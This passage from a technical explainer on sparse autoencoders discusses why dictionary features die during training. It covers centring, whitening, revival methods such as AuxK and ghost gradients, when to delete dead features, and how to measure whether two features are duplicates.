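For $k = 64$ and $M = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 5$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.85, so the two shares are $\Phi(-0.85)$ and $\Phi(1.57)$. At $\gamma = 15$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.28, so the shares are $\Phi(-0.28)$ and $\Phi(2.14)$.

| $\gamma$ | Pre-activation never positive | Never among the top 64 | Features left alive |
|---|---|---|---|
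| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 130 |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

The third column includes the features in the second. Half of all features point away from the mean, so the ReLU share can't exceed 50%. The TopK share can go much higher because, at the extreme, TopK selects the same 64 features on every input.

### How well the formulas hold up

Simon and colleagues first varied $\gamma$ in artificial activations, and more features died each time they raised it. They then measured $\gamma$ and the starting death rate in 454 combinations of model and layer from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for deaths by ReLU and 0.89 for deaths by TopK, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

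A rank correlation only checks the order of the predictions, but some of the predicted percentages can be checked too. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of their features dead, as the formula predicts. The ReLU formula is less accurate when activations have occasional extreme values, because these turn on features that the formula counts as dead. In some ESM3 layers, the strongest signals reached about 8 standard deviations instead of 4.26. In the two most affected ESM models, some layers had 5% to 15% fewer ReLU deaths than predicted.

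The correlations also depend on rescaling each token's activations to a common length before measuring $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, opposite in sign to the prediction. The step is reasonable, because multiplying an activation vector by a positive number doesn't change which features rank highest. But anyone who computes $\gamma$ from raw activations could badly misjudge a vision model.

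### Why training doesn't fix the offset

An SAE can learn to remove the offset, because its encoder subtracts a trainable bias from the input. If that bias reached the mean, the shifts would disappear. Simon and colleagues found that the bias moves too slowly to help when $\gamma$ is high. In artificial data with $\gamma$ at 5 or below, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 training steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or above, it covered only 50% to 70% in 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of features were still dead.

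They then froze the bias at $\gamma = 20$ to see which deaths depended on it. Features that had died only because they missed the TopK cutoff still revived within about 200,000 steps, as the selected features' activations fell. Features with permanently negative pre-activations never revived. Even with a trainable bias, some features' pre-activations dropped below zero during the early revivals as the selected features' activations fell, and those features died. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths cancelled about half of the revivals.

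The bias learns the mean slowly, partly because the gradient for an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, which is very large in the outlying entries, while the gradient for the bias is not. The live features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the features and trained only the bias, it reached about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

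Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the mean, which $\gamma$ doesn't capture. The mean vector in AlphaFold3 is about 160 times as long as in the ESM3 layer with the same $\gamma$. After equal training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3. AuxK, an extra loss meant to revive dead features, did not noticeably speed up learning of the bias.

### Centring and whitening

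Mean-centring avoids the wait by setting the bias to the mean before training starts, which makes every shift zero. Simon and colleagues report that this cut the share of dead features at initialisation from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. The 83% and 98% figures also appear in their appendix as after-training results, so they may describe a later stage. But a separate table for AlphaFold3 at initialisation shows a similar fall, from 99% to 1%.

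The choice of centre matters because, in a few models, a small number of tokens with huge activations pull the mean away from the typical token. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, subtracting the mean raised the death rate from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, lowered it to zero.

Bricken and colleagues had already set their bias to the geometric median in 2023, so an uncorrected offset at the start of training probably didn't cause their ultralow-density cluster. The L1 penalty remains the better explanation for the cluster. Simon and colleagues also saw this penalty kill features in a centred SAE that began with none dead. About 80% died during training at the strongest penalty they tried.

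Centring lowered the starting death rate in Evo1, a genomic model, only from 96% to 73%. In the layer tested, 4 of the 4,096 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary, contained 99% of the variance. Features aligned with those 4 directions had the largest pre-activations, so TopK selected them on almost every input. The early layers of several other models had a milder form of the same problem, with 20% to 26% of features dead after centring.

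Whitening removed these residual deaths, bringing the death rate at initialisation to zero on every model tested. It rotates the centred activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that the variance is equal in every direction. When Simon and colleagues gradually evened out Evo1's variances, deaths fell steadily and reached zero about 60% of the way to full whitening. This is good evidence that the uneven variance caused the deaths.

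Whitening reduces reconstruction quality. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested it on two language models in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. The accuracy of classifiers that use a single SAE feature rose by about 7%, but the share of variance that the SAEs reconstructed fell by about 5%. They suggest that SAEs trained on whitened data may use some of their capacity for directions that contain only noise.

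### Low-rank attention outputs

Uneven variance is also the main suspect in a rival explanation of feature death in language models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, studied the output of attention layers, which move information between tokens. They measured how many dimensions the activations really use with the effective rank. Let $s_j$ be the spread of the centred activations along their $j$-th principal direction, and let $p_j$ be its share of the total:

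$$p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_m s_m}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

Two directions with equal spread have an effective rank of 2, but if one has 90% of the spread, the effective rank is 1.4. Attention outputs had an effective rank equal to about 60% of their number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

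Wang and colleagues then compared feature death rates in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional activations. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 32 active per token.

| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Attention output: dead | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 3,664 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 3,611 | 45.7% |
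| 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 3,634 | 0.3% |

Attention outputs had more dead features in every layer, but rank alone can't explain the death rates. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet 45.7% of features were dead in layer 15 and 0.3% in layer 23. Sparsity also matters a great deal. Raising the number of active features per token from 32 to 128 cut the death rate in the layer 15 residual stream to 0.1%.

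The better evidence comes from an intervention by Wang and colleagues, who restricted the starting weights to the directions in which attention outputs vary most. In layer 15, with 50 features active per token, the number of dead features fell from about 16,000 to 4. Restricting the weights to random directions made the problem worse. At a million features, the method had to be combined with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a feature's running averages only when its gradient isn't zero. The combination reduced the share of dead features from 87% to under 1%.

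Even so, this doesn't isolate low rank as the cause, and Wang and colleagues say the mechanism is unresolved. They centred the activations to measure rank but started the SAEs' biases at zero, so any mean offset was still present in training. If the mean lies largely outside the high-variance directions, restricting the weights to those directions also removes most of the offset, and the method could work partly by centring the activations. Training SAEs on the same attention outputs with and without centring would show how much of the effect is due to rank.

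Simon and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect the offset. In their tests, centring left many features dead only where the effective rank was below about 2% of the number of dimensions, and attention outputs have a far higher effective rank. But the comparison is loose because Simon and colleagues calculated effective rank from variances, which gives lower figures than Wang and colleagues' method. They also counted dead features at initialisation, in smaller dictionaries trained on other activations.

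### What dead features imply for pruning

A feature can be dead at initialisation because its random encoder row points away from the mean. The data may still contain another concept it could have represented, so a dead feature does not necessarily mean that the dictionary had more entries than the data needed.

Other causes of death give almost as little evidence that a dictionary has surplus features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists poor initialisation, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and dominant features that leave the rest with no useful role. Only the last suggests a surplus, and even then the dominant features may represent the data poorly, like the single feature that covers two concepts in Tang and colleagues' example. *Aligned Training* (2026) found that about 20% of features were dead in standard ReLU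 SAEs with roughly 4,000 features. Constraining how the weights could change brought this close to zero, so most of those features could evidently have fired under different training.

A researcher can learn more by recording which features are dead before the first training step and when the others stop firing. If many are dead at the start, the researcher can use $\gamma$ and the effective rank to decide whether to centre or whiten the activations before training again. Features that are still dead after retraining are better evidence of a surplus, provided the learning rate and the sparsity penalty aren't too high.

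Results on ESM3 show how much a researcher could lose by pruning too early. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching feature, defined as one with an F1 score above 0.7. An uncentred SAE with 8,192 features matched 73 concepts, while a centred one with 2,048 features matched 100. Deleting the larger SAE's dead features would have left the count at 73, whereas retraining it at full size with centring raised the count to 127.

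## Should dead features be revived or deleted?

Reviving dead features during training is usually worth trying, because they are not necessarily surplus and AuxK, a widely used method, adds only about 10% to training compute. After training, deletion is the better default. Revival methods usually increase the number of live features, but there is much less evidence that the revived features are useful.

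### Resampling

Resampling gives a dead feature new weights, copied from an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. Bricken and colleagues did this four times during training. They measured the loss on a large random set of inputs and drew one input for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss. They set the feature's decoder direction to the chosen input, scaled to length one, and pointed the encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the live features' encoder rows. They then set the feature's bias to zero and cleared Adam's running averages for the changed weights.

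The new feature should fire on the input it was copied from, so it gets a gradient again. Its encoder row has a small norm, which keeps its first activations small so that they disturb the rest of the dictionary less. But a single input usually contains several concepts, so the copied direction needs further training. K-SVD, a classical algorithm for learning dictionaries, replaces unused entries in a similar way.

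### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as an improvement on resampling. The method leaves a dead feature's weights in place and adds a term to the loss that gives them a gradient. A feature counts as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. Each training step then includes five extra operations:

1. Compute the reconstruction error as usual.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead features, using an exponential in place of ReLU.
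3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error.
4. Measure the squared difference between this output and the error.
5. Rescale the result to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

The exponential is always positive and increasing, so even a feature with a very negative pre-activation gets a gradient. Because the scaled output is shorter than the error, training can usually reduce the extra term by making the output larger, which raises the pre-activations. Anthropic reported very few dead features, often none. The SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live features, but the method roughly doubled the computation.

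Google DeepMind's interpretability team repeated the work in 2024 and found that ghost gradients did worse than resampling. Ghost gradients became competitive when the team multiplied the extra term by the share of features that were dead. The fifth operation is a likely reason they did worse without this scaling, because it makes the extra term as large as the reconstruction loss even when only a few features are dead. The team saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling.

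Anthropic also changed its view, reporting in March 2024 that several of its earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements after bug fixes and other changes to training. A note on its ghost-gradients post refers to that update. The new set-up, which Anthropic described in April, starts the encoder as a copy of the decoder, lets decoder directions have any length, and raises the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5% of training. Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end, which left little for resampling or ghost gradients to improve, and neither lowered the loss.

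### AuxK

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced, also trains dead features to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave. It is simpler than ghost gradients and much cheaper. Let $\mathbf{r}$ again be the error on an input, and let $D$ be the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead features with the largest pre-activations $z_i$ on that input. The auxiliary loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert \mathbf{r} - \hat{\mathbf{r}} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_{i \in D} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

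and training minimises $\mathcal{L} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$. Gao and colleagues typically set $\alpha$ to 1/32 and chose a $k_{\text{aux}}$ close to half the number of dimensions, such as 512 for GPT-2 Small. Training was not very sensitive to either setting. The cost is only about 10% because the main pass has already computed every pre-activation, which is the expensive part.

AuxK suits TopK SAEs because a dead feature in $D$ competes only with other dead features, not with the $k$ features whose larger pre-activations kept it inactive. AuxK has little direct effect on live features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which applied AuxK to the 256 dead features with the largest pre-activations, notes that the auxiliary gradients directly reach only those features and the bias that the encoder subtracts from every input. Changing that bias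 can still affect every feature's later pre-activations.

Gao and colleagues' two best-known death rates, 90% without countermeasures and 7% with them, come from different models and SAE sizes, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the countermeasures alone. The 90% comes from tests on GPT-2 Small, using SAEs with about 2 million features. The 7% comes from an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4, which they did not have the resources to train to convergence. They credit the improvement to AuxK combined with tied initialisation, in which each encoder row starts parallel to its decoder direction. A feature initialised this way first fires on inputs that contain its own direction, so it is more likely to reduce the reconstruction error straight away.

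ReLU limits what AuxK can do because a dead feature with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and gets no gradient. AuxK can still keep features from reaching that state. Simon and colleagues studied features that had been inactive only because they missed the TopK cutoff, while the selected features' activations were falling. With AuxK, almost none of the features that left this group ended up with negative pre-activations when $\gamma$, the size of the mean activation relative to the activations' spread, was 20 or less. Almost all of them did when $\gamma$ was 30.

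### Leaky AuxK

In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models that process both images and text, and many of their inactive features had negative pre-activations. To give these features a gradient too, they replaced the ReLU in AuxK's auxiliary pass with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 and leaves positive ones unchanged. They didn't change the main pass.

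They tried or considered two other replacements first. Using the raw pre-activations made the auxiliary output 7 to 14 times as large as the error it was supposed to match, so the auxiliary term dominated training. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, equals about 0.69 at zero, so every feature near the threshold would contribute a constant amount, which would add up in a large dictionary.

Feature 4 in the four-feature dictionary from the first section shows the differences. Its decoder direction is (0, 1). On the input (2.6, 0.8), its pre-activation is −2.6 and the error is (0.04, 0.28). The table leaves out the coefficient $\alpha$. A negative gradient means training raises the pre-activation.

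| Activation in the auxiliary pass | Output of feature 4 | Gradient on its pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (AuxK) | 0 | 0 |
| Raw pre-activation | −2.6 | −5.76 |
| Softplus | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Leaky ReLU | −0.026 | −0.006 |
| Scaled exponential (ghost gradients) | 0.14 | −0.15 |

The raw output is about 9 times as long as the error, while the leaky output is about a tenth as long. However, the leaky output is negative, and the decoder's gradient is proportional to it. Training therefore moves the decoder direction away from the error while it moves the encoder towards firing. The exponential avoids this conflict because its output is always positive.

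The direct evidence for leaky AuxK is one artificial test in which features with negative pre-activations got no gradient under ReLU but some under the leaky version. The test confirms that the formula works as intended, but it doesn't measure how many features recover in a real SAE.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the recovery is limited. When Yao and colleagues trained an SAE from scratch on their full set of objectives, which includes the auxiliary term, 3,371 of its 8,192 features (41%) became inactive. Training first on reconstruction alone for 2,000 steps reduced this to 1,927, and doing so for 6,000 steps reduced it to 142. Preventing features from dying seems to have worked much better than trying to revive them.

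### The pre-activation loss and bias initialisation

In January 2025, Anthropic described two further measures, both for JumpReLU SAEs. The first is a small penalty on features that don't fire. If $\theta_i$ is the threshold that feature $i$ must exceed, the pre-activation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$$

Anthropic's printed formula has the activation $f_i$ where the formula here has $z_i$. But $f_i$ is zero for every silent feature and would give the encoder no gradient, so the name of the loss probably indicates the intended variable better than the printed formula does.

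The penalty pushes a silent feature's pre-activation up by the same amount on every input. The average gradient on the encoder row of a feature that never fires is $-\lambda_P \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2\, \boldsymbol{\mu}$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation vector, so training turns the row towards the mean. This should help features that are dead because their encoder rows point away from the mean. AuxK can't reach these features. But unlike AuxK, the penalty ignores the reconstruction error, so it doesn't steer the feature towards what the dictionary lacks, and the feature has to learn something useful after it starts firing.

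This push also applies to live features whenever they are inactive, which is on nearly every input. Anthropic therefore used a very small coefficient, 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The second measure is to set the starting biases from data. Anthropic runs a subset of the data through the untrained encoder and chooses each feature's bias so that the feature fires on a share 10,000/$M$ of inputs, where $M$ is the number of features. In a dictionary of a million features, each feature starts by firing on 1% of inputs, and about 10,000 are active on each input. The sparsity penalty rises from zero throughout training, which gradually reduces the number of active features. No feature should start dead, because its bias cancels any offset the mean gives it.

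Anthropic called the pre-activation loss extremely helpful and considered the initialisation important, but it published no dead-feature rates for either and had not extensively tested the parts of the set-up separately.

### Does revival improve reconstruction?

Reviving dead features probably improves reconstruction when most of a dictionary is dead, but does little when few features are dead. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with many dead features had substantially worse reconstruction, while Anthropic saw no benefit from revival once fewer than 1% of features were dead.

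*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much reconstruction improves when fewer features die. Naihin and Stambler trained two versions of an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, both with AuxK. In one version, an unstable parameter killed about 43,000 features within 500 training steps, and AuxK couldn't revive them. By the end, 83% of the features were dead. The more stable version had only 0.4% dead, and so about six times as many live features, but it reconstructed only 5 percentage points more of the variance (77.2% versus 72.1%). The instability may also have hurt the surviving features, so even this gain may not come entirely from the extra ones.

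### Does revival produce better features?

The most direct test of usefulness found no gain. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings, the vectors a search system uses to match questions with documents. They used one collection of medical texts for training and tested retrieval on that collection and five others. Their SAEs for embeddings from Google's Gemini model had 9,216 features.

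| Active features per text | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29.4%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14.1%) | 184 (2.0%) |

The figures are averages over three training runs. The average of 38 dead features has a 95% interval of ±116, so the number evidently varied a lot between runs, but the fall from 2,713 is far larger than this variation.

AuxK didn't improve retrieval in any of the 12 comparisons. On the training collection, retrieval stayed about the same. On the other five collections, it stayed about the same in seven comparisons and got worse in three. The largest drop was on a set of medical questions from an online forum, where the score for the top ten results fell from 39.6 to 33.1 out of 100.

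This may be because the revived features learned details specific to the training collection. In other tests, Bouchacourt and Brison found that larger dictionaries often transferred less well. With 128 active features and a different embedding model, increasing the dictionary from 3,072 to 21,504 features lowered the score on one outside collection from 71.8 to 64.5. Reviving thousands of features also enlarges the working dictionary, so it could have a similar effect. But retrieval is only one use of an SAE, and the study didn't test whether the revived features were interpretable.

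*SynthSAEBench* reports a result more favourable to revival. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted the auxiliary loss to the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs. Compared with the standard auxiliary loss, this produced fewer dead features and a better SAE, especially when few features were active per input. Because the benchmark's true directions are known, its quality scores are better evidence than a count of live features. However, the experiment compared two auxiliary losses, so it doesn't show how much worse the SAE would have been without one.

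### Cosine-scored SAEs

Naihin and Stambler's main experiment shows how much two dictionaries can differ even when almost all their features are alive. In a standard encoder, a feature's pre-activation grows with the length of the input vector as well as with how well their directions match. Many language models rescale activations to a common length before each layer reads them, so the SAE responds to a quantity that the model largely discards. Naihin and Stambler replaced the pre-activation with

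$$s_i(\mathbf{x}) = e^{b}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_c \rVert^{a} \cos(\mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{w}_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_c$ is the input minus the decoder bias, and training chooses $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is 0, only direction matters. If $a$ is 1, the score is the usual dot product with a unit-length encoder row, multiplied by a constant. In their preferred version, each feature has its own $a$ and $b$. The average $a$ ended up at 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5.

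Naihin and Stambler's main comparison used AuxK for both the cosine encoder and the standard one, and at least 99% of features were alive in each. Both SAEs reconstructed 77% of the variance, and a language model judged about 20% of the features in each to be interpretable. But when they tested how well the best single feature could classify text by properties such as its language, the average accuracy was 81.3% for the cosine encoder and 66.7% for the standard one.

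Most of the gap came from features that the standard SAE had not learned. About 56,000 of the standard SAE's live features had no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. A count of live features includes all of them, although they added almost nothing to classification accuracy. They may still represent something that the eight classification tasks don't cover. The standard SAE was better at classifying sentiment, for example.

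Naihin and Stambler turned AuxK off only in a separate set of smaller runs, with 16,384 features and a tenth of the training data.

| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Dead, standard encoder | Dead, cosine encoder | Gain in variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5 points |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6 points |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6 points |

On Gemma 2 2B, 54% to 69% of features died with the standard encoder, compared with at most 0.1% with the cosine encoder. Changing the scoring rule alone therefore prevents some deaths, though far from all of them on Qwen.

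Judging from these runs, AuxK may keep a standard SAE's features alive partly by letting them become detectors of vector length. This is unconfirmed, because the runs with and without AuxK also differed in dictionary size and training time. Classifying text with SAEs that differ only in whether they were trained with AuxK would test it.

### The case for deletion

Deleting a feature that never fires on the sample doesn't change any of the sample's reconstructions. In a TopK SAE, the feature never takes one of the $k$ places, so removing it doesn't change which other features are active. The remaining features don't need retraining, whereas the pruning by Ge and colleagues required it because they also removed features that fired.

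Deletion makes the SAE smaller and faster. Each feature has an encoder row, a decoder direction and a bias. The Gemini embeddings have 3,072 entries, so each feature in that SAE has 6,145 parameters, and the 2,713 dead features account for about 17 million of the SAE's 57 million parameters. Deletion can reduce computation almost in proportion to the share of features removed. Code that exploits sparsity can already skip inactive features everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass, which Gao and colleagues found accounted for much of the remaining computation.

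Reviving dead features during training takes extra compute, which has to be justified. If a share $q$ of features is dead, the compute per live feature is $1/(1-q)$ times what it would be with none dead. AuxK raises total compute by a factor of about 1.1, so if it revives every feature, it lowers the compute per live feature whenever $q$ is above 9%. Ghost gradients double the compute and break even only at 50%. By this measure, AuxK was clearly worth using on the Gemini embeddings, where 29% of features were dead. But the calculation treats all live features as equally valuable, and the retrieval results suggest that the revived ones were of little use for retrieval.

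The main risk of deletion is that the feature was rare rather than dead, and revival carries the same risk. A feature that fires once per million tokens on average has a 14% chance of staying silent for 2 million tokens, the window that Anthropic used for ghost gradients. Resampling would overwrite such a feature. AuxK would push it to reconstruct the error left by the other features, which may be unrelated to its concept. Gao and colleagues note that their 10-million-token window sets a rough lower limit on how often a feature can fire. A researcher who deletes a feature after training can at least keep a copy of its weights and restore the feature if the copy fires on new text.

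### When to revive and when to delete

Before training, the best choice is to prevent features from dying by centring the activations, initialising the encoder parallel to the decoder, and setting the biases so that every feature fires on some inputs. These steps add almost no compute.

If many features still die during training, AuxK is suitable for those whose pre-activations are sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. It can't help features whose pre-activations are always negative, so resampling or the pre-activation loss is a better choice for them. Deleting features early in training is risky because some recover. In Gao and colleagues' tests with AuxK, tied initialisation or both, the number of dead features rose sharply at first and then generally fell.

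Reviving dead features is most likely to help when reconstruction is poor and much of the dictionary is dead. A smaller dictionary is more attractive when reconstruction is already adequate, when revived features keep dying, or when the SAE has to work on data unlike its training set. In any of these cases, it's worth training one SAE with revival and one without, and comparing their performance on the intended task instead of their number of live features.

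After training, a researcher can safely delete features that never activate on a large sample of the text the SAE will be used on. There are two main exceptions. An auditor looking for rare behaviour should keep these features, since storing them takes little space. If many features were already dead at the first training step, the researcher should retrain the SAE with a better initialization before deleting anything.

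## How can one tell that two features are the same?

Two features can match in their direction, in the inputs they fire on, or in their effect on the model's output, and a pair can match in one of these ways but not the others. Of the useful tests, decoder cosine similarity takes the least compute, and a value above 0.7 is far higher than chance produces in a typical dictionary. But it doesn't measure whether two features fire together, which matters just as much when deciding whether one can replace the other.

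### Four measures

Researchers compare features $i$ and $j$ by their decoder directions $\mathbf{d}$, their encoder rows $\mathbf{w}$, their activations $f$, or their effects $\mathbf{e}$ on the model's output:

$$s_{\text{dec}} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{enc}} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert \lVert \mathbf{w}_j \rVert}$$

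$$s_{\text{act}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{e}_i \rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{e}_j \rVert^2}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The effect $\mathbf{e}_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the change in the output, such as the scores for each possible next token, when $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ is subtracted from the activation vector. The last two formulas follow *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026), which also works out how far the measures can disagree.

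| Measure | What it needs | Cost for 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder or encoder cosine | The SAE's weights | About 5 trillion multiplications for 2,304-dimensional activations, or seconds on a modern GPU |
| Activation similarity | A sample of text | One pass over the sample, plus a running total for each pair that fires together |
| Effect similarity | A sample of text and the rest of the model | One extra run of the later layers per feature and input, or 6.5 million runs at 100 inputs per feature |

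Decoder cosine doesn't measure when features fire. Suvorikova and colleagues construct an SAE in which two features share a direction, but one fires when a concept is weak and the other when it is strong. Their decoder cosine is 1, but their activation similarity is 0. Features with a high cosine can also have different effects on the output. Let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let two features point along $\mathbf{u} + 0.2\,\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{u} - 0.2\,\mathbf{v}$. Their cosine is 0.92, but if the $\mathbf{u}$ component has no effect on later layers, the two features push the output in opposite directions.

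Encoder cosine can overstate or understate how similar two features are. The ultra-rare features that Nanda found had nearly identical encoder rows but scattered decoder directions. Rows with low cosine similarity can also produce highly correlated pre-activations, because that correlation depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their pre-activations have a correlation of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98.

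Zhang and Wang give another reason to distrust encoder cosine. They argue that an encoder row must be nearly perpendicular to the mean activation, or the feature would fire on almost every input, so the row reflects sparsity more than meaning. They measured median angles of 88 to 93 degrees, but this is weak evidence because random directions in hundreds of dimensions are also within a few degrees of perpendicular. The constraint also restricts the row along only one direction, so the row can still carry meaning in all the others.

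Activation similarity can't distinguish concepts that always occur together at proportional strengths, because their features have a similarity of 1 even if their directions are perpendicular. It also overstates the similarity between features that fire often. Two unrelated features that each fire at a constant strength on a share $p$ of inputs have a similarity of $p$, which is 0.01 if they fire on 1% of inputs but 0.5 if they fire on half. Subtracting each feature's mean activation first gives the correlation coefficient, which is zero for the unrelated features in both cases.

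Effect similarity is the measure most relevant to removing a feature, but it compares effects only where the features fire. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the output depends linearly on the activation vector, effect similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. Two features that never fire together therefore have an effect similarity of zero, even if they would change the output in the same way.

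The measured effect also depends on which token the researcher uses. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, removed features from language models one at a time and compared the next-token probabilities before ($p$) and after ($p'$) with the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

Researchers usually measure a feature's effect at the token where it fires most strongly, but that token depends on the dictionary. When Noël matched features between released Gemma Scope dictionaries, pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.9 shared their strongest token only 52% to 60% of the time. In six SAEs that Noël trained from the same starting weights, the choice of token accounted for 67% of the variation in measured effects. The KL divergence also measures only the size of an effect, so two features can have equal values while promoting different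 words.

Near-duplicates may distort these measurements further. Noël suggests that when one of a pair is removed, the other still partly represents the concept, which would make each look less important than it is. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, however, features with closer neighbours had slightly larger effects (correlation 0.22), whereas this mechanism alone would give them smaller ones.

### How similar are random directions?

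The cosine of two random directions in $n$ dimensions is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of $M$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2 \ln M}$ standard deviations above the mean. If a dictionary had $M$ random directions, the closest neighbour of any given feature would therefore have a cosine near

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}}$$

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries. For 65,000 features, $\ln M$ is 11.08 and the formula gives $\sqrt{22.16/2304} = 0.098$, which slightly overestimates the typical value of about 0.09. Replacing $M$ with the number of pairs, 2.1 billion, shows that the most similar pair would have a cosine near 0.14.

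A cosine of 0.7 is 34 standard deviations above the mean and 0.9 is 43, so neither can be a coincidence. A cutoff of 0.2 would be enough to rule coincidence out.

But features with related content also have similar directions, so ruling out coincidence doesn't establish duplication. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 features, Noël found a median nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.27, about three times the chance level. Thresholds such as 0.7 and 0.9 are therefore choices about how much difference to tolerate. When one direction replaces another and is scaled to fit as closely as possible, a share $1 - s_{\text{dec}}^2$ of the original's squared length remains unexplained, which is 51% at 0.7 and 19% at 0.9. By this standard, even 0.9 allows a noticeable difference, and 0.7 is a threshold for related features. For example, the broad beer feature in the first section had a cosine above 0.7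 with each of its five narrower relatives.

The average cosine between a dictionary's features is little help in finding duplicates. Suvorikova and colleagues give a lower limit for the average squared cosine, which is about $1/n$ for large dictionaries, where $n$ is the dimension of the feature vectors. Random directions are already close to this limit. But according to their results, each feature in a 65,000-feature dictionary at the limit could still have up to 55 neighbours with cosines above 0.7. Examining each feature's nearest neighbours is therefore a better way to find duplicates.

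Zhang and Wang tested whether features whose decoder directions have higher cosine similarity are also closer in meaning. They had a language model describe each feature based on the text that activated it most strongly, converted the descriptions into vectors, and compared 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs. Features with more similar directions tended to have more similar descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.42 overall and positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs.

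A rank correlation of 0.42 means decoder cosine explains only about 18% of the variation in how the pairs rank on description similarity. That is enough to choose candidate pairs, but too little to decide whether the two features in a single pair are the same. Some of the mismatch may reflect a real difference between the measures, since the descriptions depend on when a feature fires and decoder cosine doesn't.

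### Do sparsity penalties remove duplicates?

Zhang and Wang argue that sparsity removes features with similar encoders but not those with similar decoders. Two features with the same encoder fire on the same inputs at the same strength, so one feature with the direction $\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{d}_j$ could replace both, giving the same reconstruction with a smaller sparsity penalty. The penalty doesn't favor merging features that share only a decoder direction.

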